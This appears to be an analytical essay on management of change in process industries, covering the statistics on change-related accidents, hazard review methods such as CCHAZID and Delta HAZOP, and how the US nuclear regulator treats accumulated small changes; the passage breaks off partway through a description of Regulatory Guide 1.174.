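Judging how dangerous accumulated changes are from four accidents, however well documented, requires knowing how common such changes are in plants that have no accident. Suppose half of all plants had a similar history of poorly reviewed changes. The chance of finding that history at four randomly chosen plants would be about 6 percent, so finding it at four accident sites would suggest a connection. If nine in ten plants had such a history, the chance would be 66 percent, and the finding would be very weak evidence. These four accidents are also not a random sample, and accidents selected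 because changes contributed to them will all involve changes.

A change at the Altona refinery in September 1998 may have been safe, or it may have contaminated fuel without anyone finding out. The dose of Neutramine D reached 40 mL a minute while the refinery was making aviation gasoline. No contamination was discovered, although an engineer at Moorabbin later recalled heavy deposits in fuel systems about 18 months before the crisis. Tests on older fuel found no significant ethylene diamine, but its concentration falls in storage.

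AIChE's *Effects from Changes May Take Years to Appear* (2023) describes another British refinery, which had rerouted a waste stream into a storage tank without documenting the practice. Flammable liquid collected in the tank, and operators who knew about it drained it from time to time. This went on for more than ten years. In 2011, the tank exploded during cleaning and killed four people. The change might have seemed successful if the tank had never needed cleaning.

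The best comparison is with the other water injection points at Humber, which ConocoPhillips reviewed before the restart. In the first phase of the review, six had been part of a formal inspection scheme. Of the remaining 16, five had no inspection history and another five had not been inspected for more than three years. The company's checks after the fire found significant corrosion at one injection point, where it replaced the pipework, and four points that needed inspecting more than once a year. Neglect was therefore common at the refinery, and most of the neglected pipes had not failed.

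## How often does change review fail, and how good is the evidence?

ConocoPhillips's review of the Humber injection points was unusual because it counted the neglected pipes that had not failed. Most statistics on change review start from accidents or violations and leave out the changes that went well. Published figures for the share of accidents that involve poor change control range from under half a percent to 80 percent, but none measures how often change reviews fail.

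### What the accident databases count

In *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident*, Piong, Chin and colleagues (2017) started with more than 1,000 chemical industry accidents from 1990 to 2015. They kept the 630 they could relate to process safety management and assigned each to one or more of its elements, such as training or operating procedures. This produced 1,633 assignments, about 2.6 per accident. Management of change ranked sixth, with 149 assignments (9.1 percent). Process hazard analysis ranked first, with 17.7 percent.

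The 9.1 percent figure is a share of causes, although the paper presents it as a share of accidents. If each accident counted only once under management of change, the share of accidents is 149 out of 630, or 24 percent, and under 15 percent of the original thousand or more. The paper's abstract lists the French database ARIA as a source, but its method section lists a German one instead. The paper does not explain how the researchers assigned accidents to management of change, or show whether a second person would have agreed.

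Coders may disagree about the cause of an accident, because most accidents have several. *Ageing plant*, a set of HSE slides by Berry from about 2013, describes an explosion in gas ducting that was full of holes. A replacement valve lacked the stops that had kept the original from closing fully, the hazard analysis had missed the scenario, and operators routinely overrode the automatic controls. One coder might correctly record the cause as ageing, another as poor change control and a third as poor hazard analysis.

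*Practical experience with Management of Change* (Laughland, 2018) reports a keyword search of eMARS, the European Union's database of major accidents. Laughland's firm, ABB Consulting, tried a wide range of search words on reports from 1979 to August 2017 and read more than 100 entries individually. It found only four reports out of 891, or 0.4 percent, that explicitly involved management of change. Laughland finds this hard to believe and considers the entries very poor. He is surely right to doubt the figure, since a keyword search can find only accidents whose reporters thought to mention change. Piong and colleagues also used eMARS, among other databases, so much of the gap between his 0.4 percent and their 24 percent probably comes from how the accidents were coded.

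At the other extreme, Piong and colleagues cite a 2013 paper for the claim that 80 percent of large-scale incidents trace to failures in management of change. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own count. A broad enough definition could produce it, because almost every plant has changed in some way before an accident. The announcement of ARIA's *Small Or Big Changes, Not Managing Them Can Be Risky!* (2019) mentions many examples in the French database but gives no number.

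### Ten accidents out of how many changes?

An accident database can't show how often changes lead to accidents, because it has no record of the changes that didn't. Suppose that ten accidents in a region follow badly controlled changes. If the plants there made 1,000 changes in the same period, one in 100 led to an accident, and a sensible manager would stop making changes until somebody found out why. If they made 100,000, the rate is one in 10,000, but the ten accident reports would look the same.

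Even with that denominator, the result would be the rate of accidents per change, not the rate of bad reviews, because reviewers can miss a serious hazard without an accident following. If one bad review in 50 ends in an accident, ten accidents imply 500 bad reviews, which would be half of all reviews in the first case and 0.5 percent in the second. The "one in 50" is invented, like the other numbers, and a real figure would be hard to obtain because somebody would have to find the bad reviews that did no harm.

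Some of the ten changes may also have had no review. Laughland says that nobody used the change procedure in any of his four eMARS accidents, though his table states this clearly for only three. Changes that were never submitted cannot show how well reviewers work, so they should be counted separately, as a share of all the changes that needed review. A company where many changes escape review has to get better at recognising changes, and more skilled reviewers would not help it much.

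Trends in these shares are also hard to interpret. Piong and colleagues say that the contribution of management of change has not decreased over 20 years, but they publish no annual figures. Suppose poor management of change caused 10 out of 100 accidents in one decade. If better maintenance then cut the other 90 accidents to 40, the share due to change would double to 20 percent, even though change review had not got worse.

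### What inspectors and auditors find

Inspections avoid one of these problems, because inspectors can visit plants that have not had an accident. OSHA ran a national programme of refinery inspections from 2007 to 2011. *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs* (Marshall, 2012) reports that OSHA spent about 1,000 hours on each inspection and had planned almost all of them in advance. Accidents, complaints or referrals had prompted 73 percent of its earlier process safety inspections.

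The refinery inspectors issued just over 1,000 citations, or formal notices of violation, under the process safety standard. Management of change accounted for 92 of them, or 9.0 percent, and 39 of the 92 were for failing to establish or implement a change procedure. In a parallel programme at chemical plants, the share was 5.5 percent. The closeness of the refinery figure to Piong and colleagues' 9.1 percent means little, because theirs is a share of accident causes rather than violations.

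Citations are also a poor guide to the number of unreviewed changes. One of Marshall's examples covers 47 changes to operating procedures and 58 to alarm settings. The totals also depend on how hard inspectors look. OSHA averaged 2.3 citations per process safety inspection before 2007 and 11.2 in the refinery programme, and plants are unlikely to have become five times worse. Marshall attributes the pattern of citations partly to the programme's priorities and to better training of inspectors. OSHA's *Refinery NEP First Year Inspection Results* (2009) explains that the sample left out refineries in the agency's Voluntary Protection Programs. Those programmes recognise sites with good safety systems and low injury rates, so the inspected refineries were probably somewhat worse than average.

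Nearly all the citations described in OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017) are for changes that went ahead with no review, such as a bypass around a control valve, new intervals for inspecting pipes, and a shed near a hydrocracker. Most of the others are for temporary changes with no time limit or an expired one. The guide gives no example of a review that reached the wrong conclusion, like the one at Humber in 2000. An inspector can identify a missing form much more easily than a bad judgement, so citations are reasonable evidence that changes escape review but very weak evidence about the quality of reviews.

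Some failures of change control also appear under other headings. The refinery inspectors issued 37 citations for missing or incorrect piping and instrumentation diagrams, and OSHA notes that inaccurate diagrams may indicate a problem with management of change.

Audits examine how a procedure works in more detail, but cover fewer sites. Laughland summarises five: two at companies that volunteered, two that followed criticism from insurers, and one after a serious incident. In three of the five, temporary changes needed better control. Common problems across his firm's wider audit work include vague definitions of change, untrained users and no tracking of unfinished actions. These findings are useful to anyone writing a procedure, but sites selected this way can't represent the industry.

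The same applies to *Common Failures in Management of Change* (Clarke, 2019), which draws on Clarke's nearly 25 years of visiting plants as a risk engineer for insurers. He doubts that he sees any part of process safety management abused more often than management of change, except perhaps work permits. He has seen sites with hundreds or even thousands of open changes, many of which nobody intended to carry out. Some of a backlog may therefore be abandoned ideas, which makes Ozog and Stickles's figure of 1,000 open changes a weaker sign of danger.

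More worryingly, Clarke observes that when sites require a HAZOP for every change, the backlog becomes so large that small changes start to bypass the system. Such a site's rules would look strict, but its records would show few small changes. A researcher who used those records as the missing denominator would therefore undercount changes where control was worst.

Work orders would make a better denominator, and Laughland's firm advised a British power station to audit them. Suppose an auditor picks 300 completed work orders at random and finds that 60 needed a change review and 12 of those never got one. The escape rate would be 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 32 percent. Several sites could run this audit every year and compare results. The audits would still miss creeping change, which generates no work orders.

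### Creeping change in the North Sea

The main official evidence on creeping change comes from Key Programme 4 (KP4), HSE's study of ageing offshore installations. HSE launched the programme in 2010. By then, according to Berry, about half of the fixed platforms in British waters had outlived their design lives. HSE had first run a pilot study with three operators, for which it wrote standard sets of questions on general management, structural integrity, fire and explosion, corrosion, and mechanical systems.

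HSE's *Ageing and life extension of offshore installations* says that the KP4 inspections, carried out onshore and offshore between 2011 and 2013, examined whether operators were managing the risks of ageing effectively. Energy Voice reports that they covered 33 installations. KP3, an earlier HSE programme on maintenance, had covered nearly 100, which Berry puts at about 40 percent of the total. If the total had not changed much, KP4 covered about one installation in eight.

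Goff and colleagues, whose laboratory helped HSE analyse the inspection data, report that KP4 found insufficient systems for dealing with creeping change. Cooper and Brooker, in *Offshore*, quote a similar finding about plans to manage the consequences of creeping change. HSE's *Benefits of data management and data trending in the UK Continental Shelf* adds that the industry could use trends in its data better and had not identified suitable leading indicators (measurements that give early warning). These findings support one another, since people are unlikely to notice a gradual change without comparing measurements over time.

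KP4 is better evidence than an accident database in one respect, because the inspectors did not have to wait for creeping change to cause an accident. But they assessed formal systems, which may not reflect practice, since an operator without one might have an engineer who notices everything, while an operator with an excellent one might ignore it. Neither Goff and colleagues nor Cooper and Brooker say how many of the 33 installations fell short, or what would have counted as sufficient. KP3 did produce a proportion, with the infrastructure in poor condition at more than half of the installations inspected.

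Goff and colleagues also say the effects of creeping change are relatively uncommon but rarely trivial, and again give no figure. Weaknesses in the systems could still be widespread, as at Humber.

Statistics on ageing are a poor substitute for statistics on creeping change. Ageing includes corrosion that a company has measured and planned for, while creeping change includes drifting procedures and lost expertise, which may affect a new plant as much as an old one. Berry reports that about 60 percent of major accidents at onshore sites involved technical integrity and that ageing contributed to half of those, or about 30 percent of the total. The European database gives a similar figure for ageing, about 28 percent of major losses of containment. The same database yielded only 0.4 percent for change control, perhaps because report writers find it easier to describe a corroded pipe than a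 review that never happened.

### Accumulated changes and stronger procedures

None of these studies separates accidents due to accumulated change from accidents due to one bad change. Piong and colleagues sort their 149 cases into five types:

| Type of change | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requested changes to equipment, controls or facilities | 68 | 45.6% |
| Changes after a breakdown or failure | 46 | 30.9% |
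| Temporary changes | 15 | 10.1% |
| Administrative changes | 12 | 8.1% |
| Organisational changes | 8 | 5.4% |

Each case appears under only one type, so the coding would omit the most important feature of an accident like Himeji, where several changes combined. The first type also includes raising production without upgrading the equipment, so the table would group a gradual increase over many years with a single badly designed modification.

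One of Laughland's four eMARS accidents may have been caused by accumulated changes. An electrician died in 2011 after a site had made many changes to a process without using its change procedure. Laughland doesn't say in the summary whether the changes acted together or one of them was enough to cause the accident.

OSHA's citations were unlikely to reveal accumulated change, because the American rule doesn't require employers to assess the combined effect of successive changes. The nearest example falls under a different part of the standard. A refinery employer had not resolved a hazard analysis team's recommendation to evaluate the effects of higher throughput in a crude unit, including the effects on its relief system.

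None of these sources compares accident rates at sites with stronger and weaker change procedures. Laughland mentions a company that began tracking its failures to complete change reviews and reduced them from 120 to zero by 2007. This suggests that people finish the paperwork when it is tracked, but he gives no accident figures. HSE's onshore ageing programme came closer to comparing sites. It held performance data on 246 sites by 2012, and those that contracted out their integrity management appeared to do worse, according to Berry. But the comparison used inspectors' assessments of how sites managed ageing, so it can't show whether better change review prevents accidents.

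A proper comparison would need a lot of data. Suppose sites with strong procedures have one accident per 10,000 changes and sites with weak ones have two. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 230,000 changes in each group, with about 70 accidents in total. At 500 changes per site per year, that means following nearly 50 sites in each group for ten years. An insurer might have enough clients, but it would also have to allow for differences in their size, age and processes.

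Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting missed hazards instead of accidents. An independent team could repeat a random sample of reviews at each site and count the serious hazards that the first reviewers missed. It could then review the same changes together and separately count any hazards that arise only from their combination. The second count would measure the hazards created by accumulated change, though both counts would depend on the team's skill.

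## Which methods look for accumulated change, and do they find it?

Each change review covers one modification, so teams need other ways to look for accumulated change. They can revalidate the hazard analysis, hold a workshop on creeping change, or search operating data for signs that the plant has drifted from its design. In published trials, these methods found real problems, even at a site that had just updated its HAZOP. None of the trials measured how many problems the teams missed.

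### Revalidating the hazard analysis

American law requires a revalidation at least every five years but leaves the method open. *Guidelines for Revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis* (2023), from AIChE's process safety centre, CCPS, sets out a sequence in which the team first judges the old study: its method, the information behind it, any errors of logic, any hazards it left out, and what became of its recommendations. The team then gathers the plant's records since that study, including change reviews, incident reports, audits, maintenance records, and organisational changes that never went through MOC. Maintenance records may include jobs that should have had a change review, such as fitting the stiff gasket in the sulphur dioxide line.

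*Best practices for PHA Revalidation* (2019), a poster from the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, adds a direct search for changes that escaped review. The team compares the drawings and operating procedures with the MOC records. If a pipe or an instruction has changed without a record, the team should analyse the change in detail. The poster also recommends looking for changes upstream and downstream that affect the unit.

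This search depends on accurate drawings, so somebody also has to compare them with the plant. IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024) suggests spot checks in the field for obvious differences, such as an added valve or a new pipe between two lines. Walking round the plant with a drawing would have revealed the Flixborough bypass, but it would not reveal a wider impeller inside its casing, a new alarm setting or a more concentrated feed. Goff and colleagues report that offshore diagrams of control loops often do not match the control system in place, which is also hard to see on a walk round.

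The team then decides whether to update the old study, redo it, or redo some parts and update the rest. According to CCPS, the choice depends on whether the requirements have changed significantly, whether the old study is deficient, and whether there have been too many changes or surprises since it was done. To update the study, the team keeps the old worksheets and revises the entries that changes affect. To redo it, the team goes through the process again with the guidewords.

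Updating a study is quicker than redoing it, but an update can repeat the original study's omissions. Suppose a team studying the Geismar reboilers in 2001 had not considered an idle reboiler with its valves closed. A team updating that study in 2006 would have looked for changes since 2001, found none to the reboilers, and repeated the omission. Redoing the study would have given the team another chance to consider that case, though a team with the same beliefs might have missed it again.

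A redo has a different weakness, because the team may judge the plant's current state correctly without noticing how it is changing. The IChemE Safety Centre explains that the international standard for HAZOP assumes a plant in as-new condition, and so does not require the team to collect MOC records. In Chemical Processing's *Take The Right Steps With Hazard Assessments* (2022), Kerin goes further, claiming that a redone HAZOP would not detect a trip system that had begun to activate more often. That seems too strong, because the Safety Centre's guidance lists demands on safety systems among the information that an ordinary HAZOP already requires. A good team could notice the trend, but no guideword would prompt them to look for it.

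Process Improvement Institute prefers an "evergreen" analysis, which staff update at the end of every change review, or monthly, so that it is never more than about a month behind. This would give the next reviewer a much better baseline. It would not help with creeping change, which happens without a change review and so would not trigger an update. Somebody would also still need to set aside time to consider the updates together.

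### A one-day search for creeping change

HSE's inspections of ageing offshore installations found weak systems for handling creeping change. The Energy Institute, a British professional body, then paid HSE's laboratory to develop a method for finding such change. The method, creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID), is a workshop in which a team uses keywords and questions to recall what has changed. *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) describes it as a screening tool, faster and less detailed than a conventional hazard identification study. It is meant to uncover what a company ought to know but has overlooked.

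The study leader first chooses a target, which can be a whole site, one module or a single safeguard. The method works best on something large enough to have undergone many changes. For a small target, Goff and Holroyd recommend discussing the whole site first. The keywords cover four themes:

- equipment and infrastructure
- the process
- the workforce and organisation
- ageing plant

The team includes specialists in process safety, mechanical engineering and control systems, as well as managers, operators and maintenance staff. Operators know how the plant actually runs, but may not want to tell their managers. Goff and Holroyd therefore call for a chairman with some independence, ground rules, and an assurance that nobody will suffer for raising an awkward subject. For each keyword, a scribe records the change, the problems it could cause, possible safeguards, and any action, with a name,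 a date and a priority.

Goff and Holroyd's team tried the method at three sites belonging to the energy company Centrica:

| Site | Time and target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-fired power station, with few changes | Half a day on the site, half a day on its steam dump | The steam dump was ageing and in use more often than its designers had intended |
| Onshore gas terminal, with extensive changes and a recently updated HAZOP | One day on the separation and methanol module | Fewer problems than elsewhere, but some that came from changes made to solve other problems |
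| Offshore gas storage facility, moderately complicated | One day on the whole site | One offshore worker joined for the afternoon and added much that nobody else knew |

The steam dump is a good example of creeping change, because more frequent use had worn out equipment that nobody had modified. The other published findings are a mix that includes a study that had stalled because the person doing it changed posts, a new design with no input from human factors specialists, trouble keeping drawings up to date, and a lack of rules for overriding trips. These findings are useful, but most are weaknesses in how the company managed its sites, and Goff and Holroyd do not show that any of them had combined into a serious hazard.

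At the first two sites, the team scored some of the problems for frequency and consequence, then multiplied the two scores. The leaders dropped the scoring before the third pilot because it added little to the outcome. That is understandable in a quick screening exercise, which needs only rough priorities to decide what to study next. But without scores or counts, outsiders can't tell how serious the findings were.

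The terminal is the most interesting of the three sites because its results suggest that an updated HAZOP and a CCHAZID find different things. They do not prove that the HAZOP accounts for the smaller number of findings, because the team spent its day there on one module, whereas at the other two sites it also considered the whole site. The leaders also added keywords as they went along, so the test differed slightly at each site.

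The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) estimates that one day is usually enough for a CCHAZID workshop, while updating a HAZOP takes several days or weeks. It recommends holding the workshop as part of a site's regular reviews, and also whenever many changes have built up, problems are developing or an incident investigation indicates a need for one.

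### What E.ON found

*Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards* (Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) describes how HSE and the energy company E.ON adapted the method for many small generating sites. E.ON chose a pilot site based on the number of modifications and incidents, the hazards present, and the opinions of operators and site leaders. Because one team may run several sites, E.ON used separate templates for the organisation and for the site. The questions include whether leaks are increasing, what proportion of alarms people ignore, and whether any equipment has gone uninspected.

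The team looked back five years, because people could probably remember that far and few would have left. A change like the water injection at Humber, made 20 years before the pipe burst, would fall outside that period. The question about uninspected equipment might still have led somebody to the pipe.

For each change, the team asked how the site had managed it. If it had gone through E.ON's MOC process, they discussed it no further, on the grounds that the company audits that process. Otherwise they recorded the worst event it could lead to, and rated the likelihood as high, medium or low. Three published examples show how this worked:

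- Staff had moved a fire system's heat detector away from a boiler because the boiler's normal heat kept setting it off. They had followed the manufacturer's advice, but the detector might now miss a fire. The team rated the likelihood as high and asked for an independent assessment of the new position.
- A containment wall around a heat and power unit had gone through MOC, so the team did not analyse it.
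- A boiler that recovers waste heat had undergone many changes, all through MOC. The team nevertheless asked for a revalidation of its HAZOP to include them all.

If the workshop had skipped every reviewed change, it would have missed changes that are dangerous only in combination. It still considered the waste-heat boiler because the template also includes a question about whether there have been lots of changes to the site or its equipment. That question is by far the best feature of E.ON's version. However, the workshop only referred the problem to the HAZOP team, which has to find out whether the changes to the boiler interact dangerously.

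Holroyd and colleagues report better communication between departments, clearer responsibilities and a more questioning attitude among participants. They do not report the number of hazards found or any measurements of attitudes before and after the exercise. E.ON must have found the exercise worthwhile, since it plans to repeat it every five years and to use an annual questionnaire to identify sites that need one sooner.

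### Delta HAZOP

ExxonMobil developed Delta HAZOP because repeated HAZOPs of the same unit were finding less and less. *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards* (Kenny, 2019) describes its use at the company's Fawley site in southern England. The team studies what has changed since the last HAZOP and pays particular attention to whether the main safeguards still perform as their designers assumed. Despite its name, the method does not use guidewords.

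Most of the extra work comes before the workshop, when somebody collects change reviews, drawings with the alterations marked, years of process data, and records of near misses, safety device failures, and how often each device has had to act. In the workshop, the team hears an overview of the changes, checks what happened to the previous HAZOP's recommendations, and goes through the MOC list and incident records. It then examines the marked drawings and finally looks for subtle changes in areas such as staffing, testing, utilities and procedures.

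Process data can reveal changes that nobody decided to make. Kerin's *Delta Force* gives the example of a device that designers expected to activate once a year but that activates every two months. If its chance of failing each time is unchanged, the accident it prevents is now six times as likely. Because the comparison is with the original design assumption, the increase remains visible however slowly it came about.

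At Fawley, a team noticed many near-miss reports about high-level alarms on distillation towers. The towers' safety valves open to the atmosphere, like those on the tower whose overfilling caused the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. An earlier assessment had rated the risk as low and relied on operators responding to the alarm. Since that assessment, the worst alarm had gone off 14 times, far more often than in previous years.

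The team traced many of these alarms to a shortage of steam, which the site diverted to more critical users. Two or three unplanned shutdowns a year had become common, and each restart risked overfilling a tower. On a visit to the unit, the team saw that the alarm was connected so low that it lay within the normal range of the level control, so operators could become used to hearing it. Maintenance staff had also cut testing of the alarm from several times a year to once every three or four years, although its record was good.

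The extra restarts raised the estimated frequency of an overfill tenfold, and the team decided it could not rely on operators to respond to the alarm during a restart. The risk became medium, and the study reported it as eight medium risks, one for each of the unit's similar towers. This single discovery is the clearest published case of a method finding accumulated change before an accident.

Kenny reports that Delta HAZOP halves the review time but needs more preparation, and that it produces about half as many comments as expected from a HAZOP, but more of the serious ones. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company that invented the method and rest on Fawley's first two studies, which were compared with HAZOPs of similar units, not the same ones. A full HAZOP team with the same alarm data might also have found the overfilling risk.

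Kenny acknowledges that a Delta HAZOP misses whatever the previous team missed. He suggests alternating it with full HAZOPs, which on a five-year cycle would mean a full HAZOP every ten years. The IChemE Safety Centre permits several Delta HAZOPs in a row if the unit still qualifies each time. Alternating seems safer, since an omission could otherwise last as long as the plant.

Qualifying is also hard for the plants that most need help. Kenny requires at least two previous HAZOPs, with nearly all their findings resolved, and a working MOC system that has controlled every modification. The Safety Centre accepts one good HAZOP from the operating period, but advises redoing it in full if the drawings omit changes or there has been a significant incident or near miss. A strict reading of that advice might have ruled out the Fawley study, which began with near misses.

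Kerin's suggestion that Delta HAZOP might have helped at Altona has some support. The method's questions cover new chemicals, so a study in the mid-1990s should at least have discussed Neutramine D. Process data would also have shown the rising dose in late 1999. But the Cessna's forced landing came only three months after the first caustic pump was removed, so a study held every five years had about a 1 in 20 chance of falling in that period. The Safety Centre's checklist also excludes matters that a company's HAZOPs normally leave out, and gives product quality as an example. A team that followed it could have set aside whether the fuel was fit to use, which was the question that mattered at Altona.

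### Safeguards out of service at the same time

Five years is too long to wait for a check when two safeguards are out of service now. Offshore operators use an operational risk assessment to decide whether, and under what conditions, they can keep running with an impaired safeguard. Goff and colleagues found that several of these assessments may be in force at once and that their cumulative effect can be hard to judge. Some companies use them to manage a maintenance backlog, so temporary repairs become almost permanent.

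A simple remedy is to limit how many temporary changes and overrides may be open at once. The methods above come close to this but don't set a number. Kenny has the team check whether temporary changes have been open too long, and the IChemE Safety Centre recommends focusing on those the site has extended, in case it needs a permanent solution. A numerical limit would be easy to enforce and would push staff to finish old jobs before starting new ones.

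However, the number of overrides is a poor measure of danger. Suppose two vessels each face one emergency a year, and each has three independent safeguards that fail one time in ten. Each vessel would then be expected to have an accident once in 1,000 years. If one safeguard is overridden on each vessel, an accident is expected on one or the other once in 50 years. If both overrides are on the same vessel, that rises to about once in 10 years. A limit of two overrides would allow either arrangement, although the second is about five times as dangerous.

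Joint assessment deals with this by grouping impaired safeguards according to the accident they prevent. Whenever another safeguard goes out of service, the assessor lists everything already impaired for that accident and recalculates the risk with all of it missing. In the example, two separate assessments would each have assumed that the other two safeguards worked and given a figure of once in 100 years, whereas the joint figure for that vessel is once in 10 years. The method needs an accurate register of impairments, and the register will omit a detector that staff have moved or a spray nozzle behind a scaffolding pole unless somebody reports it. Goff and colleagues give good reason to use joint assessment by describing the problem of overlapping assessments, but they describe no trial of a remedy, and there is little evidence of how well companies apply the method.

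### How the methods compare

The table compares the methods against the three routes by which changes accumulate. The entries are judgements based on how each method works, because nobody has measured detection rates.

| Method | Approved separately, dangerous together | Never submitted for review | Creeping change | How often | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated hazard analysis | Good, if the team discusses the changes together | Fair, if it compares records with drawings | Weak | Every five years or sooner | Days or weeks |
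| Redone hazard analysis | Good, if the drawings are accurate | Fair | Weak without trend data | In place of some updates | Usually the highest |
| CCHAZID | Weak, but can identify clusters of changes | Good, if people remember | Good | Every five years at E.ON, or when problems appear | About a day for a team |
| Delta HAZOP | Good | Fair | Good where the plant keeps data | Alternating with full HAZOPs | Half the meeting time of a HAZOP, with more preparation |
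| Joint assessment of safeguards | Good, but only for impaired safeguards | Weak | Weak | At each new impairment | Small each time, but continual |
| Comparing drawings with the plant | None by itself | Good for visible equipment | Weak | At least at each revalidation | Depends on the share checked |

A site could sensibly use a one-day CCHAZID to decide where to focus a longer HAZOP. One of the Centrica sites similarly planned to use its CCHAZID results in its next review of process hazards. A site would also need joint assessment, because temporary combinations may come and go between studies.

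Apart from Delta HAZOP's check on design assumptions, these methods mostly cover changes made since the last study or in the last five years. None includes a running total of the margin lost since the plant was built. A site that wants a cumulative limit on its flare load, for example, will have to keep that total separately.

### What a fair test would need

The Centrica and E.ON pilots had no control group. Managers, engineers and operators who spend a day discussing what has changed will probably find something, with or without keywords. A fair test of CCHAZID would therefore compare it with an ordinary discussion of the same length among similar people. A test of Delta HAZOP would compare it with a full HAZOP of the same unit, using separate teams that did not see each other's results. Both teams should have the same operating data, because otherwise any difference in their results could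 come from the data rather than the method.

Independent assessors who did not know which method had produced each finding would then remove duplicates and rate how serious the rest were. They would separately record any hazard that arose only from a combination of changes. Researchers would need to repeat this at many sites, including some with poor records, because the methods may work well only where managers already have changes under control.

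Comparing two teams' lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if it found half of all hazards, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams found 25, so they missed about five. The number missed is probably higher, since a hazard that is hard for one team to see is likely to be hard for the other.

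Past accidents could provide another test, because their outcomes are known. Researchers could give teams the disguised records of a plant like Himeji, ending the day before the explosion, along with the records of similar plants that had no accident. The comparison is needed because teams that raised the alarm about every plant would also flag the dangerous one.

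## How do nuclear, aviation and medical-device regulators keep count of small changes?

Chemical plants have methods for finding accumulated change, but these methods do not keep a running total. The nuclear, aviation and medical-device industries come closer. American nuclear plants can express their overall risk as a number and add the effect of each change to it. Aviation regulators consider earlier modifications when they decide which safety standards a new one must meet. Medical-device makers compare each new version with the last one the regulator cleared. All three approaches help, but none limits the total change since the original design.

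### Changes that a nuclear plant can approve for itself

An American nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and calculates how it would cope with a set of accidents. Section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets the operator change what the report describes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as long as the effects are small enough. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* lists eight effects that require a licence amendment first. Four of them are more than a "minimal" increase in:

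- the frequency of an accident that the report analyses
- the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction
- the consequences of such an accident
- the consequences of such a malfunction

The other four are a new type of accident, a malfunction with a new result, a breach of or change to the design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and a departure from the report's calculation methods.

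The word "minimal" dates from 1999. Until then, an operator needed approval if a probability or consequence "may be increased" at all. According to NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), a strict reading of those words had burdened the industry with no clear benefit to safety. The commissioners had directed that the new rule allow minimal increases (NRC staff paper, 1999).

The NRC defined a "minimal" increase in an accident's consequences as no more than 10 percent of the margin between the calculated radiation dose and the legal limit. The new dose must also stay within the agency's guideline for that accident, if there is one. In one NRC example, an accident with spent fuel would give a person at the site boundary a thyroid dose of 50 rem, and the limit is 300. The margin is 250 rem, so an increase of up to 25 is minimal. A modification that raises the dose to 70 rem can go ahead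 without NRC approval, because the increase is only 20 rem and the guideline for this accident is 75. In another example, control room staff would receive 4 rem and their limit is 5. An increase of up to 0.1 rem is minimal, so a change that adds 0.5 rem needs approval even though the total would stay below the limit.

This threshold is much better than the one at the invented flare header, which rose as the header filled up. It would also have caught the pump whose outlet pressure rose 2 psi at a time, because with a margin of 14 psi, any increase above 1.4 psi would have gone to the regulator.

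The restriction on calculation methods limits how far operators can gain margin by recalculating. In an example from the NRC, an operator stops allowing for errors in certain instruments, which makes the plant appear further from its limits. This change needs approval because a later modification could otherwise pass only because the operator had revised the analysis first. An operator may still adopt a method that the NRC has already approved for the same purpose.

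Operators must judge each proposed change against the plant as it is now, including changes made since the safety report was last updated, and not against the plant as first licensed. The baseline therefore shifts with each change, as it does under OSHA's rule. If inspectors find that the plant differs from its safety report, the NRC can treat the difference as a "de facto" change that the operator should have evaluated, even if nobody proposed it.

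### The argument over the sum of minimal increases

A rule that lets each change use up a share of the remaining margin can be applied repeatedly. Graham Wallis, a member of the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, objected to this before the rule became final. In comments attached to the committee's *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), he wrote that successive 10 percent reductions eventually bring the margin effectively to zero. He suggested that the NRC might as well admit that it was allowing plants to approach the limits at a manageable rate.

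His arithmetic is right. Suppose a plant starts with a calculated dose of 25 rem and a limit of 300, and each change uses the full 10 percent of the remaining margin. Seven changes use just over half of the original margin, and 22 use about 90 percent. Wallis also said that the margins existed because predictions were uncertain, and that he knew of no argument that the uncertainty had shrunk.

The rest of the committee was divided. In its letter, the committee wrote that the NRC had not sufficiently justified the 10 percent figure, and asked how the agency would stop frequent use of the rule from eroding margins. Some members thought the guideline values were protection enough, and some thought the worry about 10 percent was overwrought. For doses, the guidelines do address much of Wallis's objection, because they stay fixed however often the baseline moves. If the guideline is 75 rem, the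 plant that starts at 25 rem can make only one change of the maximum size, because a second would take it to about 77.

The frequency of accidents has no such ceiling. NRC left operators to judge whether an increase is "minimal", and said they need not calculate anything. An accident must stay in its original frequency class, such as events not expected during the life of the plant, but these classes are wide. An accident expected once in 10,000 years could become ten times as frequent and still not be expected in the plant's lifetime. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, had proposed treating an increase of up to 10 percent in an accident's frequency as minimal. Twenty successive increases of 10 percent would make the accident almost seven times as frequent.

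The NRC had anticipated this problem. Its draft rule of October 1998 would have made operators describe, in each update of the safety report, how every change affected the probability and consequences of accidents and the related margins, which would have let the agency's staff assess the cumulative effect. Many commenters called this burdensome and unnecessary, and some complained that they would have to put numbers on increases they had judged only qualitatively. The NRC agreed that the burden was not warranted and dropped the proposal. Operators still send a report at least every 24 months that briefly describes each change and summarizes its evaluation. A determined reader could look for a pattern in these reports, but the rule does not require anyone to add up the effects.

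### Core damage as a common unit

Other changes need the NRC's approval whatever their size. An operator can support its application with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often each combination of failures would lead to an accident. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how the agency judges the results. Operators can choose whether to use the guide.

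The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that would damage the core. The NRC sorts proposed increases into three regions:

- **Below 1 in a million per year:** The NRC considers the change without requiring a calculation of the plant's total, unless there are signs that the total is considerably above 1 in 10,000.
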